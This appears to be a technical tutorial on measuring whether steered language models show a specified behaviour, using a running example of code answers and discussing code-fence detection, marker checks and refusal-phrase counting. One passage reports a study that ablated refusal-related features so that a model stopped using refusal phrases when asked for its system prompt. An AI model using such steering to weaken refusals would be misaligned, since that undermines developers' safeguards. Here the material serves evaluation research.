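# Measuring whether a steered model shows the specified behaviour

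## Steering, the specified behaviour and the evidence that it occurred

Steering means changing how a language model behaves when it is used, without changing the parameters that training produced. A developer can do this by adding an instruction before the user's question, such as "answer with a short working code example", or by altering the numbers the model computes while it writes. Finding out whether the replies show the wanted behaviour is harder, because a developer can easily count failures as successes.

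Some people who ask a coding question want a lesson, while others want code they can paste. OpenAI (2025) uses this choice in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, to explain why a model needs default instructions. Suppose a developer wants the model to answer coding questions with a short working example instead of an explanation.

### Steering by prompt and by activation

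*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt-based steering as putting a text that describes the wanted concept before the user's input. Activation-based steering changes the model's internal computation. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The activations passed from layer to layer are called the residual stream (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). The developer adds values to the residual stream at one layer, and the remaining layers compute from the changed numbers.

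The thing added is usually a difference between two averages. An early method took the difference between the activations on contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", according to the history in *From Weights to Activations* (2026). Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs instead, which reduces noise. Each of their pairs held the same multiple-choice question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of its opposite. They recorded the activations at that letter, subtracted, and averaged over all pairs. The examples need not come in pairs, though. The general form in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) needs only two groups of prompts:

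v = (average activation on examples of the behaviour) − (average activation on examples of its opposite)

steered activation = h + αv

Here h is the model's activation before steering, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength, which scales v. Panickssery and colleagues added αv to h at every token after the user's prompt, so the steering continues for the whole reply.

For the coding behaviour, one group would contain coding questions with short code answers, and the other would contain the same questions with explanations. Suppose a hypothetical model has two numbers per token (Llama 2 7B Chat has 4,096). If its activations average (5, 6) on the code answers and (2, 2) on the explanations, the steering vector v is the difference, (3, 4). A token with h = (8, 6) moves to (11, 10) at strength 1 and to (14, 14) at strength 2. A strength of −1 moves it to (5, 2), towards explanation.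 Strength 0 leaves the activations unchanged, which gives the unsteered baseline for the same model and questions.

The value of α alone doesn't show how large the shift is relative to the activation. In the toy case, v has length 5 and h has length 10, so a strength of 1 shifts the activation by half its length and a strength of 2 by its full length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a ratio of this kind alongside α because the typical size of the activations differs between layers and models. The same strength may therefore produce a small relative shift in one model and a large one in another.

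The developer can also choose where to read the activations. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, but a reply containing code spans many tokens. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers reading the activations just before the reply begins, reading them at its last token, or averaging them over the whole reply. Each option may give a different v for what the developer thinks of as one behaviour.

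Which kind of steering works better seems to depend on how exact the target is. Xu and colleagues had a language model score replies from 0 to 4 for the wanted concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency, then combined the scores with a harmonic mean, an average that one low score pulls down. On Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, prompting scored 3.10 overall and a difference-of-averages vector scored 1.98, compared with 0.81 for no steering. The vector scored 2.76 on the broadest targets, close to prompting, but only 0.07 on the narrowest, which required a particular string such as "(i.e.," in the reply.

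An instruction and a steering vector can also be used together. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to answers showing corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. It rose from 0.57 to 0.79 with an instruction and to 0.93 with both. They kept the vector's strength moderate because larger values degraded the text, a side effect that anyone measuring steering has to check for.

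### From a phrase to conditions

"Answer with working code, not an explanation" sounds clear until somebody has to score a reply against it. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, recommend that researchers state which properties a reply must have before they claim that steering succeeded or failed. Two systems for scoring replies suggest how to write those properties down. *DIALEVAL* (2026) splits an instruction into indivisible requirements that a scorer can verify independently, and keeps requirements on content apart from requirements on format. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026) turns coding requests into yes/no questions, each on a single condition. Treated this way, the phrase becomes four conditions:

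1. The reply contains code.
2. The code addresses the question.
3. The code works.
4. Explanation does not dominate the reply.

A reply shows the specified behaviour only if it meets all four conditions, which require different kinds of evidence. A fixed rule can detect signs of code, a language model can rate the reply, and a test can run the code.

Some of the words are still vague, especially "works". An example is the question "How do I remove duplicates from a Python list and keep the order?" A standard answer is `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, which Wichmann (2020) recommended on a Python mailing list in *Possible usage of dict comprehensions*. It builds a dictionary with the list's elements as keys. A dictionary holds each key once and keeps keys in the order they were first added, so this removes the duplicates and preserves the order.

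That last step depends on the version of Python. In version 3.6 the ordering was only a detail of the main implementation, as a contributor to the forum thread *Can I rely on dict insertion order* points out. Inada (2018), in *bpo-33609*, added it to the official documentation as a guarantee from 3.7 on. The line also fails if the elements are lists, because Python does not accept a list as a dictionary key. It also stops with an error if no list named `items` has been defined before it runs. Few programmers would call the answer broken for that reason, but a program that runs code from replies will count it as a failure unless its author has planned for this.

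So the third condition needs more detail. Given a list `items` whose elements can be used as dictionary keys, the code, run on Python 3.7 or later, must produce each distinct element once, in order of first appearance.

"Dominate" has no natural cut-off, so the developer has to choose one. Requiring fewer words of prose than of code fails on this question, because the code is one line and a single polite sentence is already longer. A limit of two sentences outside the code works better here, though it might be too strict for a question that needs forty lines of code. The developer also has to decide how to treat comments inside the code, which explain it but are also part of it. There is no single correct choice, but the developer needs to decide before looking at the steered replies, because otherwise they could end up picking the limit that makes the results look best.

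The developer could avoid the vagueness by specifying a more concrete behaviour. Xu and colleagues arrange steering targets on three levels: what to express, how to express it, and which concrete piece of text must appear. "Be practical" would be on the first level, "answer with a short working example" on the second and "include a code block" on the third. Anyone can instantly check for a code block, but a model can include one without giving a short working example.

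### Six replies

Writing replies by hand is a good way to find gaps in a specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes such a check at OpenAI. The team wrote hypothetical replies to each test prompt, people labelled them compliant or noncompliant, and the team compared those labels with the verdicts that the scoring instructions produced. The six hypothetical replies below all answer the question about removing duplicates, and no model wrote them. A "fence" is the pair of marker lines that chat programs turn into a code block.

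- **A** has one sentence, then a fenced `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`.
- **B** explains in prose how one might remove the duplicates, with no code.
- **C** has a fenced block, but the block holds only prose.
- **D** has a fenced `list(set(items))`.
- **E** has the same correct line as A, typed as ordinary text without a fence.
- **F** has four paragraphs of explanation, then the correct line in a fence.

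Reply D is the misleading one. A Python set also holds each element once, so the duplicates disappear, but according to a tutorial by the AI company Anthropic, a set does not preserve the original order. For the list 3, 1, 3, 2, the right result is 3, 1, 2, but D will typically give 1, 2, 3. If the list is already in ascending order, D can look correct.

| Reply | Contains code | Addresses the question | Works | Explanation does not dominate | Specified behaviour |
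|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| B | no | – | – | no | no |
| C | no | – | – | no | no |
| D | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| E | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| F | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Only A and E meet the specification. A flawless snippet for sorting the list would fail only the second condition, but none of the six does.

Suppose the developer has ten thousand replies and no time to read them. They might count the replies that contain a fenced block. That count is a proxy, a measured quantity used in place of the one that matters. Such proxies are common in work on steering. Pres and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that steered a model towards the topic of weddings and measured success by the frequency of words such as "bride" and "honeymoon".

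The fence is a poor proxy for the behaviour on the six replies. It picks out A, C, D and F. Three of those are false positives, replies scored as showing the behaviour when they do not: C has no code, D has code that fails, and F buries its code under a lecture. E is a false negative, a reply that shows the behaviour but is scored as not showing it. Only A and B are scored correctly. Four errors in six is not an estimate of how the fence would do on real replies, because the six are meant to provoke disagreement. Finding out how often a real model writes replies like C or E would require counting them. A stricter test that runs the code would reject D and, if it can find unfenced code, accept E, but it would still accept F.

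False positives also occur in actual steering experiments. *Sweep Less, Steer More* warns that high steering strengths often produce degenerate text, which a language model rating the output can mistake for the target behaviour, for example by scoring gibberish as hallucination. In such cases the score rises even though the steering has failed.

### Three questions about the evidence

To decide whether a reply shows the behaviour, an evaluator checks that one text against the four conditions, and the model must have written the text itself. Much early work gave the model two answers and measured which it preferred, but that preference does not always carry over to open-ended generation, where the model writes its own reply. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. It chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when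 the prompt listed the options, but when they were left out it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

One reply that shows the behaviour is weak evidence of how often the model shows it, because a model normally picks each token partly at random. In another test, Pres and colleagues steered the same model towards short-sighted choices and asked whether it would rather have a new car now or a better one in a year. At the decisive word, "latter" (wait) and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so a single run would have been about equally likely to show a success or a failure.

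Measuring a rate takes many replies, and the result also depends on the questions. Guo and Wolfe report that OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec on between 72% and 89% of 596 test prompts, depending on the model. They caution against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by how often such situations arise in real use. A developer whose coding questions all have one-line answers should likewise expect a higher rate than the model would show in real use.

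The rate of a behaviour under steering doesn't show whether steering caused it, because the unsteered model may already behave that way often. In multiple-choice tests by Panickssery and colleagues, adding the refusal vector to Llama 2 13B Chat raised the average probability of the refusing answers from 0.78 to 0.86, an increase of 0.08. The corrigibility vector produced a similar final score, 0.83, but the unsteered model scored only 0.57, so the increase was 0.26. Many models answer coding questions with code unprompted, so the baseline may account for most of a high score there.

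How the difference is stated also matters. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compares the share of replies showing a concept at each steering strength with the share without steering, and reports the largest relative increase. A rise from 5% to 10% therefore counts as a 100% increase and a rise from 50% to 70% as a 40% increase, although the second changes four times as many replies. Reporting the largest increase across several strengths also favours lucky results. Raj guards against this by choosing the strength first and then measuring on questions that weren't used to choose it.

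An average gain can also hide losses. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had a positive effect overall but often pushed individual samples in the opposite direction. If steering changes 30 replies out of 100 from explanation to working code and 10 from working code to explanation, the rate of working code rises by 20 points, and a developer who looks only at that rate will miss the 10 losses. Comparing the steered and unsteered replies to each question reveals them.

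Even a solid gain over the baseline doesn't show exactly what the steering changed. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a vector from multiple-choice questions in which the letters A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected", then reassigned the letters and applied the same vector again. On this task, the vector pushed the model more strongly towards the old letter than towards the old meaning under all five reassignments. Testing only with the original lettering would have made the vector appear to control the model's judgement of social norms.

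## Checking a reply for markers by rule

A marker check is a short program that reads a reply and returns yes or no according to a fixed rule. A developer can score ten thousand steered replies in seconds, without a language model or a human reader. The score is useful only if the marker correlates with the behaviour and the program detects the marker reliably. Code blocks can interfere with both conditions.

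### From string search to parser

The simplest check searches for a fixed string. To find out whether a reply defines a Python function, a developer could search for `def`, the keyword that begins a definition. The search also matches "default" and "undefined", since it only compares characters.

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. The pattern `\bdef\s+\w+\(` matches `def` at the start of a word, followed by whitespace, a name and an opening bracket, so it matches `def remove_duplicates(` but not "default". It would also match those characters in a comment or in a sentence about how to write a definition.

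A keyword count searches for several strings and compares the total number of matches with a threshold, or with the total for a rival list. A single stray word is then less likely to change the result, but the developer has to choose the words and the threshold.

A parser applies the grammar of a language to the whole text. Python's parser, `ast.parse`, turns source code into a tree of definitions, calls and other parts without running it. It raises an error if the text is not valid Python. A `def` inside a comment or a quoted string does not become a definition in the tree. But this parser accepts only Python, so another program must first extract the code from the reply.

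All of these checks always give the same verdict on the same text, as long as the developer keeps the software versions fixed. (`print x` was valid in Python 2 but is an error in Python 3.) They also take little compute, and anyone can inspect the rules, so a sceptical reader can write a reply that a rule misclassifies. Many steering studies instead use a language model to judge the replies, which according to *Mechanistic Indicators for Steering* (2026) only shifts the question of reliability "to another opaque model".

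### Behaviours that a rule defines completely

For some behaviours, the marker is the behaviour itself. A reply with no capital letters is all lowercase, even if it has other faults, and a reply with no commas obeys the instruction "use no comma". IFEval, a widely used benchmark, consists of instructions that a program can check in this way. Its scores become harder to interpret once developers train models on the same kind of instruction.

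Even with these rules, the developer has to make a few decisions. Python has two obvious tests for lowercase, and they give different results for a reply that consists only of digits. `reply.islower()` returns false because the reply has no letters, while `reply == reply.lower()` returns true. A search for the ordinary comma misses the Chinese one. It also finds the comma in `max(a, b)`, so a reply with that line of code breaks the rule even if its prose has no commas. Once the developer has settled such cases, the check cannot be wrong about the behaviour, because the developer has defined the behaviour by the rule.

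"Answer with a short working example" has four conditions. The first (the reply contains code) and the fourth (explanation does not dominate) come closest to being decidable by rule. For the other two, that the code addresses the question and that it works, a rule can only look for signs.

### Counting signs of JavaScript

A steering experiment shows how a keyword count performs in practice. In *Aggregate and conquer* (later retitled *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*), Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) gave two models Python programs and asked for rewritten versions with the same function, without mentioning a language. They then steered the models' activations towards JavaScript and measured how well the results translated the originals.

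A language model, GPT-4o, rated each translation from 1 to 5. To save on calls to it, Beaglehole and colleagues first ran a marker check with two lists of strings:

- **Python:** `def`, `print(`, `elif`, `self.`, `len(`, `range(`
- **JavaScript:** `function`, `console.log(`, `var `, `let `, `const `, `=>`, `has(`, `document.`, `||`, `&&`, `null`, `===`, `if (`, `else if`, `while (`

The program counted the indicators from the Python and JavaScript lists in each translation. Only translations with more JavaScript indicators than Python ones went to GPT-4o. The published Python list contains `elif` twice, which may give that word double weight, depending on how the program counts.

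The lists cover two languages, so a program in a third is a natural test. This C function returns the position of the first positive number in an array:

```c
int first_positive(int *a, int n) {
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n && a[i] <= 0) i++;
    if (i == n) return -1;
    return i;
}
```

It contains `while (`, `&&` and `if (` from the JavaScript list and nothing from the Python list. The check therefore classifies it as JavaScript by three to zero. Three other short texts give these results:

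| Text | Python | JavaScript | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The C function above | 0 | 3 | passes |
| "This function returns null if the list is empty." | 0 | 2 | passes |
| `const unique = [...new Set(items)]` | 0 | 1 | passes |
| `[...new Set(items)]` | 0 | 0 | fails |

The last two rows are both correct JavaScript for removing duplicates while keeping the order (a JavaScript set, unlike a Python one, preserves order). The shorter version fails because it contains none of the fifteen strings, and a tie counts as a failure.

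GPT-4o can still give a low rating to the English sentence that the filter wrongly accepts, but it never rates the line of JavaScript that the filter wrongly rejects. A quick first filter should therefore let doubtful cases through, but the strict rule for ties rejects them. GPT-4o may not catch the C function either, because only the keyword count tests for JavaScript. Under the published instructions, GPT-4o rates "the translation of the original program" without being told the target language, so a faithful translation into C could pass the filter and also get a high rating.

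This may have mattered little in the experiment. The models started from Python and the steering pushed them towards JavaScript, so most replies were probably in one of the two. An unchanged Python program will usually contain `def` and so not be counted as JavaScript. Two lists are not enough to tell programming languages apart in general. According to GitHub's *C# or Java?* (2019), the code-hosting site held programs in over 300 languages, and its engineers trained a neural network to recognise them in difficult cases.

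Beaglehole and colleagues also tested 15 randomly chosen programs that GPT-4o had rated 5 out of 5. Fourteen ran and passed at least five test cases, and the other did so after the team removed an extra curly brace. But all 15 had already passed the keyword count, so the result gives no information about correct programs that the count rejected. Researchers could look for those by reading a sample of the rejected replies.

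### Building a code-block check

The check for short working examples can start by requiring a code fence, then add one requirement at a time. We test it on the six replies from the previous section, of which only A and E show the specified behaviour.

**Find a fence.** The program looks for a line that begins with three backticks. As before, A, C, D and F pass, but only A shows the behaviour. The check's precision, the share of passing replies that show the behaviour, is therefore 1/4. Its recall is 1/2 because it finds one of the two replies that show the behaviour.

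A rule can **require a language tag**, which is the name of a language written directly after the opening backticks. If all four blocks carry the tag `python`, including the one in C that holds prose, the requirement changes nothing. It would remove a false positive if C had no tag, but it would remove the only correct pass if A had none. The developer also has to decide whether to accept variants such as `py`.

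*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026), a benchmark of how models mark the boundaries of code blocks, uses a rule that requires at least one block whose tag matches the requested language. But the model writes the tag itself, so it can tag any content as `python`.

To **require content**, the program removes spaces and line breaks from the block and checks that something is left. None of the six replies has an empty block, so again nothing changes. Without this check, an empty block would pass the next requirement, because Python's parser accepts empty text as a valid program. A block that holds only the comment `# your code here` passes both checks. The developer can catch it by requiring at least one statement in the parsed tree.

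**Requiring the content to parse as Python** makes reply C fail, provided that its block holds ordinary sentences with full stops. Precision rises to 1/3 and recall stays at 1/2. However, a few English phrases are valid Python. For example, `sorting is not necessary` parses as a comparison between two variables because `is not` is an operator.

The parser can also reject useful answers, since a single misplaced character is enough to make parsing fail. Code copied from an interactive Python session starts with `>>>`, which is a syntax error in a program. The command `pip install` under a `python` tag is also a syntax error. Lee and Kang asked nine models for Python functions whose documentation text mentions triple quotation marks, which also mark the end of that text. None of GPT-4o's functions parsed, because the marks ended the documentation too early.

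Reply E still fails because it has no fence. If its code is on its own line, the program can try to parse every line outside the fences and accept any that is valid Python and contains a function call. Without the function-call requirement, a line containing only the word "Dictionaries" would count as code. This version passes A, D, E and F, with a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1.

Reply F fails once the program also enforces the limit of two sentences outside the code. Counting sentences by rule can give the wrong number. For example, a program that splits the text at every full stop counts two sentences in "This needs Python 3.7". Such errors don't change the result for F, which has four paragraphs.

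| Version of the check | Replies that pass | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | A, C, D, F | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| + language tag | A, C, D, F | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| + content | A, C, D, F | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| + valid Python | A, D, F | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| + unfenced code accepted | A, D, E, F | 1/2 | 1 |
| + at most two sentences of prose | A, D, E | 2/3 | 1 |

Reply D passes every version, because none of these rules tests the order of the result. The developer could ban `set(`, but that would also reject correct answers that use a set to remember which elements have already appeared.

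The last two rows look better than they should, because anyone can make a check fit six replies by adjusting it while looking at them. Measuring the check's precision and recall on real output requires a fresh sample labelled by hand.

### Separate scores for format and correctness

A single pass-or-fail score doesn't show which requirement a reply missed. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) scored the requirements separately in a test of code repair. They gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B short faulty programs in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go, and told it to return only a fenced block with the corrected code. One score recorded whether the reply was a fenced block with no text outside it. Another recorded whether the code matched regular expressions for the expected correction, and a third recorded whether the reply met both requirements.

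One experiment compared prompts worded like an exam with prompts worded like an ordinary request. At the model's high reasoning setting, the exam wording raised the format score by 0.26, left the correction score unchanged and raised the joint score by 0.05. Each condition had only 19 items, so the two increases amount to about five replies and one reply, too few to estimate the effect well. But a developer who had looked only at the format score would have reported a clear improvement in code repair, which the other two scores barely support.

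Ahmed and colleagues scored the correction by matching patterns, without running the code, so their score is also a marker check. They report that their stricter patterns for Python led to lower pass rates, while Java and Go did better. The gap between languages may therefore come partly from the patterns.

Separate scores are also useful for the coding behaviour. Suppose steering raises the share of replies with a code fence from 40% to 90%, but the share with valid Python only from 38% to 45%. Steering has then mostly added fences, but a combined score would show only a small gain.

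### Why a fence is hard to find

The check above works only if the program can tell where a code block begins and ends. Chat models usually write Markdown, a way of formatting plain text with symbols, and CommonMark is its most precise specification. In CommonMark, a fence is at least three backticks or at least three tildes. *Nested Code Fences in Markdown* quotes this rule, which also says that a block continues until a closing fence of the same character that is at least as long as the opening one. A line with a language tag can open a block but not close one. If no closing fence follows, the block runs to the end of the document, as a CommonMark forum contributor explains in *A problem with backtick code fences*.

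A search for three backticks misses some code blocks. The source code of one detector, Docs.rs' *code block utils.rs*, lists the cases it handles with a full Markdown parser, including fences made of tildes, code marked only by a four-space indent, and blocks inside lists or quotations.

Nesting is a harder problem. Models sometimes put their whole reply inside a fenced block tagged `markdown`, especially when the user asks for a document. Here is such a reply, line by line:

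1. three backticks and `markdown`, meant to open the outer block
2. `# Removing duplicates`
3. three backticks and `python`, meant to open the example
4. `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`
5. three backticks, meant to close the example
6. `The order stays the same.`
7. three backticks, meant to close the outer block

Under the CommonMark rules, line 3 is ordinary text inside the outer block. It cannot close that block because it has a tag, and it cannot open a new one while that block is open. Line 5 closes the outer block, line 6 becomes normal prose, and line 7 opens a second block that is never closed. A parser returns one block tagged `markdown` and one empty block, so a check that requires a `python` tag finds nothing.

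A common regular expression does even worse. It matches three backticks, an optional tag and a line break, then everything up to the next three backticks. Its first match (lines 1 to 3) contains the heading and its second (lines 5 to 7) contains the sentence about order, so it misses the code on line 4. The model could have avoided these problems by using four backticks for the outer block.

Lee and Kang built LatentMD to measure how often models make such mistakes. They distinguish three types:

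- **Premature closure:** an inner fence ends the outer block too early, and the fences no longer pair up.
- **Unclosed fence:** the outer block never ends.
- **Latent collision:** the fences pair up as the model intended, but the outer one is no longer than those inside it, so a strict parser still closes it at the wrong place. The reply above is an example.

Lee and Kang gave the benchmark's 4,179 prompts to nine models. The main part, a grid of 2,160 prompts, combines 180 programming tasks with different instructions about wrapping and nesting. Of the 19,128 complete replies to the grid, 38.0% had correct content but broken boundaries. Lee and Kang counted content as correct if the reply had at least two headings, a block with the right language tag and the expected number of raw Markdown examples. They did not run the code, so their test of content also only checks for markers. When they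 added a keyword test for whether the reply completed the task, the 38.0% fell to 33.1%.

The 38% rate of broken fences applies to this grid of prompts, not to everyday coding answers. A third of the grid is a stress test that tells the model to wrap its whole reply in a fenced block, and 95.5% of those replies had broken boundaries. When the prompt forbade wrapping and the model obeyed, only 8.1% did. Other prompts gave no instruction about wrapping, and 36.9% of those replies were correct in content but broken. Nearly all of these failures were in replies that the model had wrapped without being told to. Of the replies it wrapped, 85.8% were correct in content but broken, compared with 8.3% of the rest. All the grid's prompts also ask for a Markdown document, which probably encourages wrapping more than a plain question does.

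The nine models are old ones, such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1. Lee and Kang later ran the grid on seven newer models, including some that were at the frontier in July 2026, and between 10.3% and 31.4% of replies were correct in content but broken. The newer models rarely wrapped a reply unless instructed to. When instructed to, six of the seven still failed at least 96% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed 34.7% of the time.

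Real requests give much lower rates. Lee and Kang took 248 requests from public chat logs, all for Markdown documents likely to contain code, and collected 3,798 usable replies from 16 models. About 2% of the replies had broken boundaries. The rate was 17.5% for replies that the model had wrapped and 0.77% for the others. In a smaller set of hand-written prompts, ten ordinary technical topics, such as setting up a Python environment, produced no failures, but a request about list comprehensions and loops in Python produced broken boundaries in a third of the replies. A developer who scores answers to coding questions can expect to see the problem occasionally.

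Some broken replies still display properly. Lee and Kang passed the grid's replies through four programs that turn Markdown into formatted pages, three of them more lenient than the strict CommonMark parser. In each program, about 94% of the latent collisions were visibly damaged and roughly 6% looked as intended. Readers may also overlook some of the damage. When asked for a short slide presentation about bit masks, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a page that still read like a plausible presentation, but a program that extracted the first block got only about half of the slides.

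A marker check depends more on what the program can extract from a reply than on what a reader sees. On plain documents with correct fences, a regular expression failed to recover the intended code in 2.0% of cases and a full Markdown parser in 1.0%, so either would do for most short answers. On latent collisions, the parser failed in 99.8% of cases. A better parser doesn't solve this problem, because the boundary is in the wrong place in the reply itself.

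A steering vector built from replies full of code blocks might also make the model wrap whole replies in a `markdown` fence more often. A check that requires a `python` block would then miss more working code in steered replies than in unsteered ones, and the steering would look weaker than it is. The developer can guard against this by counting the replies that open with a `markdown` fence in both groups and reading some of them by hand.

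## How a marker misleads when nobody is optimising for it

A developer who counts code fences and reports a rise in short working examples is inferring a behaviour from a marker. The inference can fail even if nobody has trained a model against the check or chosen steering settings to raise the count. It depends on three premises:

1. Replies that show the behaviour usually contain the marker.
2. Replies that don't show it rarely contain the marker.
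3. Steering doesn't change how often either group contains it.

The six replies about removing duplicates do badly on the first two. One of the two replies that show the behaviour has a fence, and so do three of the four that don't. So one of the two replies without a fence shows the behaviour, compared with one of the four with a fence.

The premise about steering concerns a change, so testing it takes two groups of replies. Let b be the share of replies that show the behaviour, s the share of those that have a fence, and f the share of all other replies that have one. Then:

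fence rate = s·b + f·(1 − b)

Suppose that b is 30%, s is 90% and f is 20%, which gives a fence rate of 41%. If steering doubles b to 60% and leaves s and f unchanged, the fence rate rises to 62%, which understates the gain but shows the correct direction. If steering instead raises f to 50% and leaves b and s unchanged, because the model puts fences around prose and failing code, the fence rate also rises to 62%, although the behaviour is no more common than before.

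This could easily happen with activation steering. A vector made by subtracting explanations from fenced code answers contains everything that differs between the two groups, including the fence. Adding the vector might turn replies like B into replies like C or F. An instruction can cause the opposite error. A model told to "reply with only the code" might drop the fence, turning replies like A into replies like E. The count would then fall while the behaviour stayed the same.

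### Apology phrases as a sign of refusal

The same premises apply to markers unrelated to code. Researchers often detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

Whether a refusal contains an apology depends heavily on the model. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and had a language model label the features of each refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%. A search for apologies would therefore miss nearly every refusal by the newer models. The rate also varied within one model family, from 14% for Qwen3-8B to 61% for Qwen3-32B. If both refused equally often, a count of apologies would make the larger model look four times as likely to refuse.

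Lists with more phrases catch more refusals, but their accuracy depends on the replies. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 replies. The list had a precision of 93.0% but a recall of 56.4%, mostly because models declined indirectly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested phrase matching on replies to XSTest, a set of prompts for finding needless refusals. Phrase matching agreed with people 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier.

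Phrase matching works very poorly on ordinary training data. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) had a language model label 4.2 million question-and-answer examples five times each. Of the replies that a widely used list of 13 phrases flagged as noncompliant, 81% had done what the user asked. The list also missed 94% of the replies that all five passes labelled noncompliant. Part of the gap comes from the paper's definition of noncompliance, which includes any reply that doesn't deliver the requested content, such as one saying that a passage doesn't contain the answer.

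Precision was also low because compliant replies outnumbered noncompliant ones by 74 to 1, even though the list wrongly flagged only about 0.6% of the compliant replies. In the biosecurity sample, the longer list wrongly flagged a much larger share of compliant replies, about 4 of 106, but its precision was high because nearly half of the sample were refusals. A phrase list that works on harmful requests may therefore be almost useless on everyday ones.

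Even an unambiguous phrase can be a misleading marker. Li and colleagues point out that models sometimes output a refusal and then provide what the user asked for.

Steering can also stop a model from using its usual refusal phrases without making it comply. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, asked Gemma-2-9B-IT for information it normally declines to reveal, such as its system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model). They then switched off 250 activation features that were especially active on such requests. A phrase-based classifier put the refusal rate at 100% before the change and 35% after it. A language model that read the steered replies still found a refusal or a deflection in 90% of them. Its rating of the model's compliance, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20, and the confidence interval included zero. The test used at most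 20 prompts, so the percentages are rough.

In a second experiment with the same kind of request, adding a vector associated with harmful content raised the frequency of words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but anyone who measured refusal by counting these terms would have reported a fourfold increase.

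Changes of this kind seem to be common. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, steered three models on 11 datasets and had a language model score 15 features of the text, including formality, repetition and ambiguity. Of the 495 comparisons with unsteered text, 424 showed a statistically significant shift. Many of the datasets had 1,000 questions, enough for even a small shift to be significant, so the shifts weren't necessarily large. Still, they were common enough that assuming steering will leave a marker tied to tone or wording unchanged is risky.

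### The answer letter as a marker

In a multiple-choice test, the answer letter is a marker for whatever the researcher assigns to it. If C stands for "expected", a steering vector may raise the probability of C by pushing the model towards the letter itself, without changing the model's judgement. This can happen because researchers often build the vector from the same kind of question.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a vector carries a letter or its meaning by reassigning the letters A (taboo), B (normal) and C (expected). They used NormBank, a dataset of social situations in which, for example, cooking food on a boat is "expected" for a chef and "taboo" for an engineer. For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they built vectors from taboo to normal, from taboo to expected, and from normal to expected. They froze each vector and its layer, position and strength before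 changing the letters.

Take the vector from taboo to expected, which under the original lettering should favour C over A. Suppose the test question now has A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. If the vector controls the meaning, A should gain on B. If it controls the letter, C should gain on A. Gao and colleagues measured both as changes in the difference between two letters' log-probabilities, then averaged over models and vectors:

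| Meaning of A / B / C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the two effects are the same quantity, so they can't be separated using the score of 4.63. In natural logarithms, that score means steering multiplied the ratio of the target letter's probability to the other letter's by about 100. In the second row, the old letter still gained by a factor of about 20, while the intended meaning lost slightly.

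Any disturbance to the activations might shift the letters somewhat, and more under one lettering than another. To allow for this, Gao and colleagues generated five random vectors of the same length as each steering vector and added them at the same point. The figures in the table are what remains after subtracting the average effect of these random vectors. This control rules out a generic response to a disturbance of that size, but it can't show whether the steering vector encodes a letter or a meaning, so the reassignment is also needed.

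Confusion about the new letters does not seem to explain the results alone. Without steering, all four models did better than chance under every lettering, averaging between 47% and 51% accuracy on a three-way choice. The letter effect also stayed larger on the 309 pairs of questions that a model had answered correctly under all six letterings.

The vector may instead have favoured the third row of the list, where C had always appeared. Gao and colleagues therefore shuffled the rows and also replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed the identifier more than the row in every model, and it carried over more weakly from C to Z and 3.

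The recording position explains much of this. They had recorded the activations just before the answer, after the model had processed the list of options. Recording them at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, cut the letter effect by 98%. Steering still didn't work, because the meaning effect was close to zero there too.

#### Where the meaning wins

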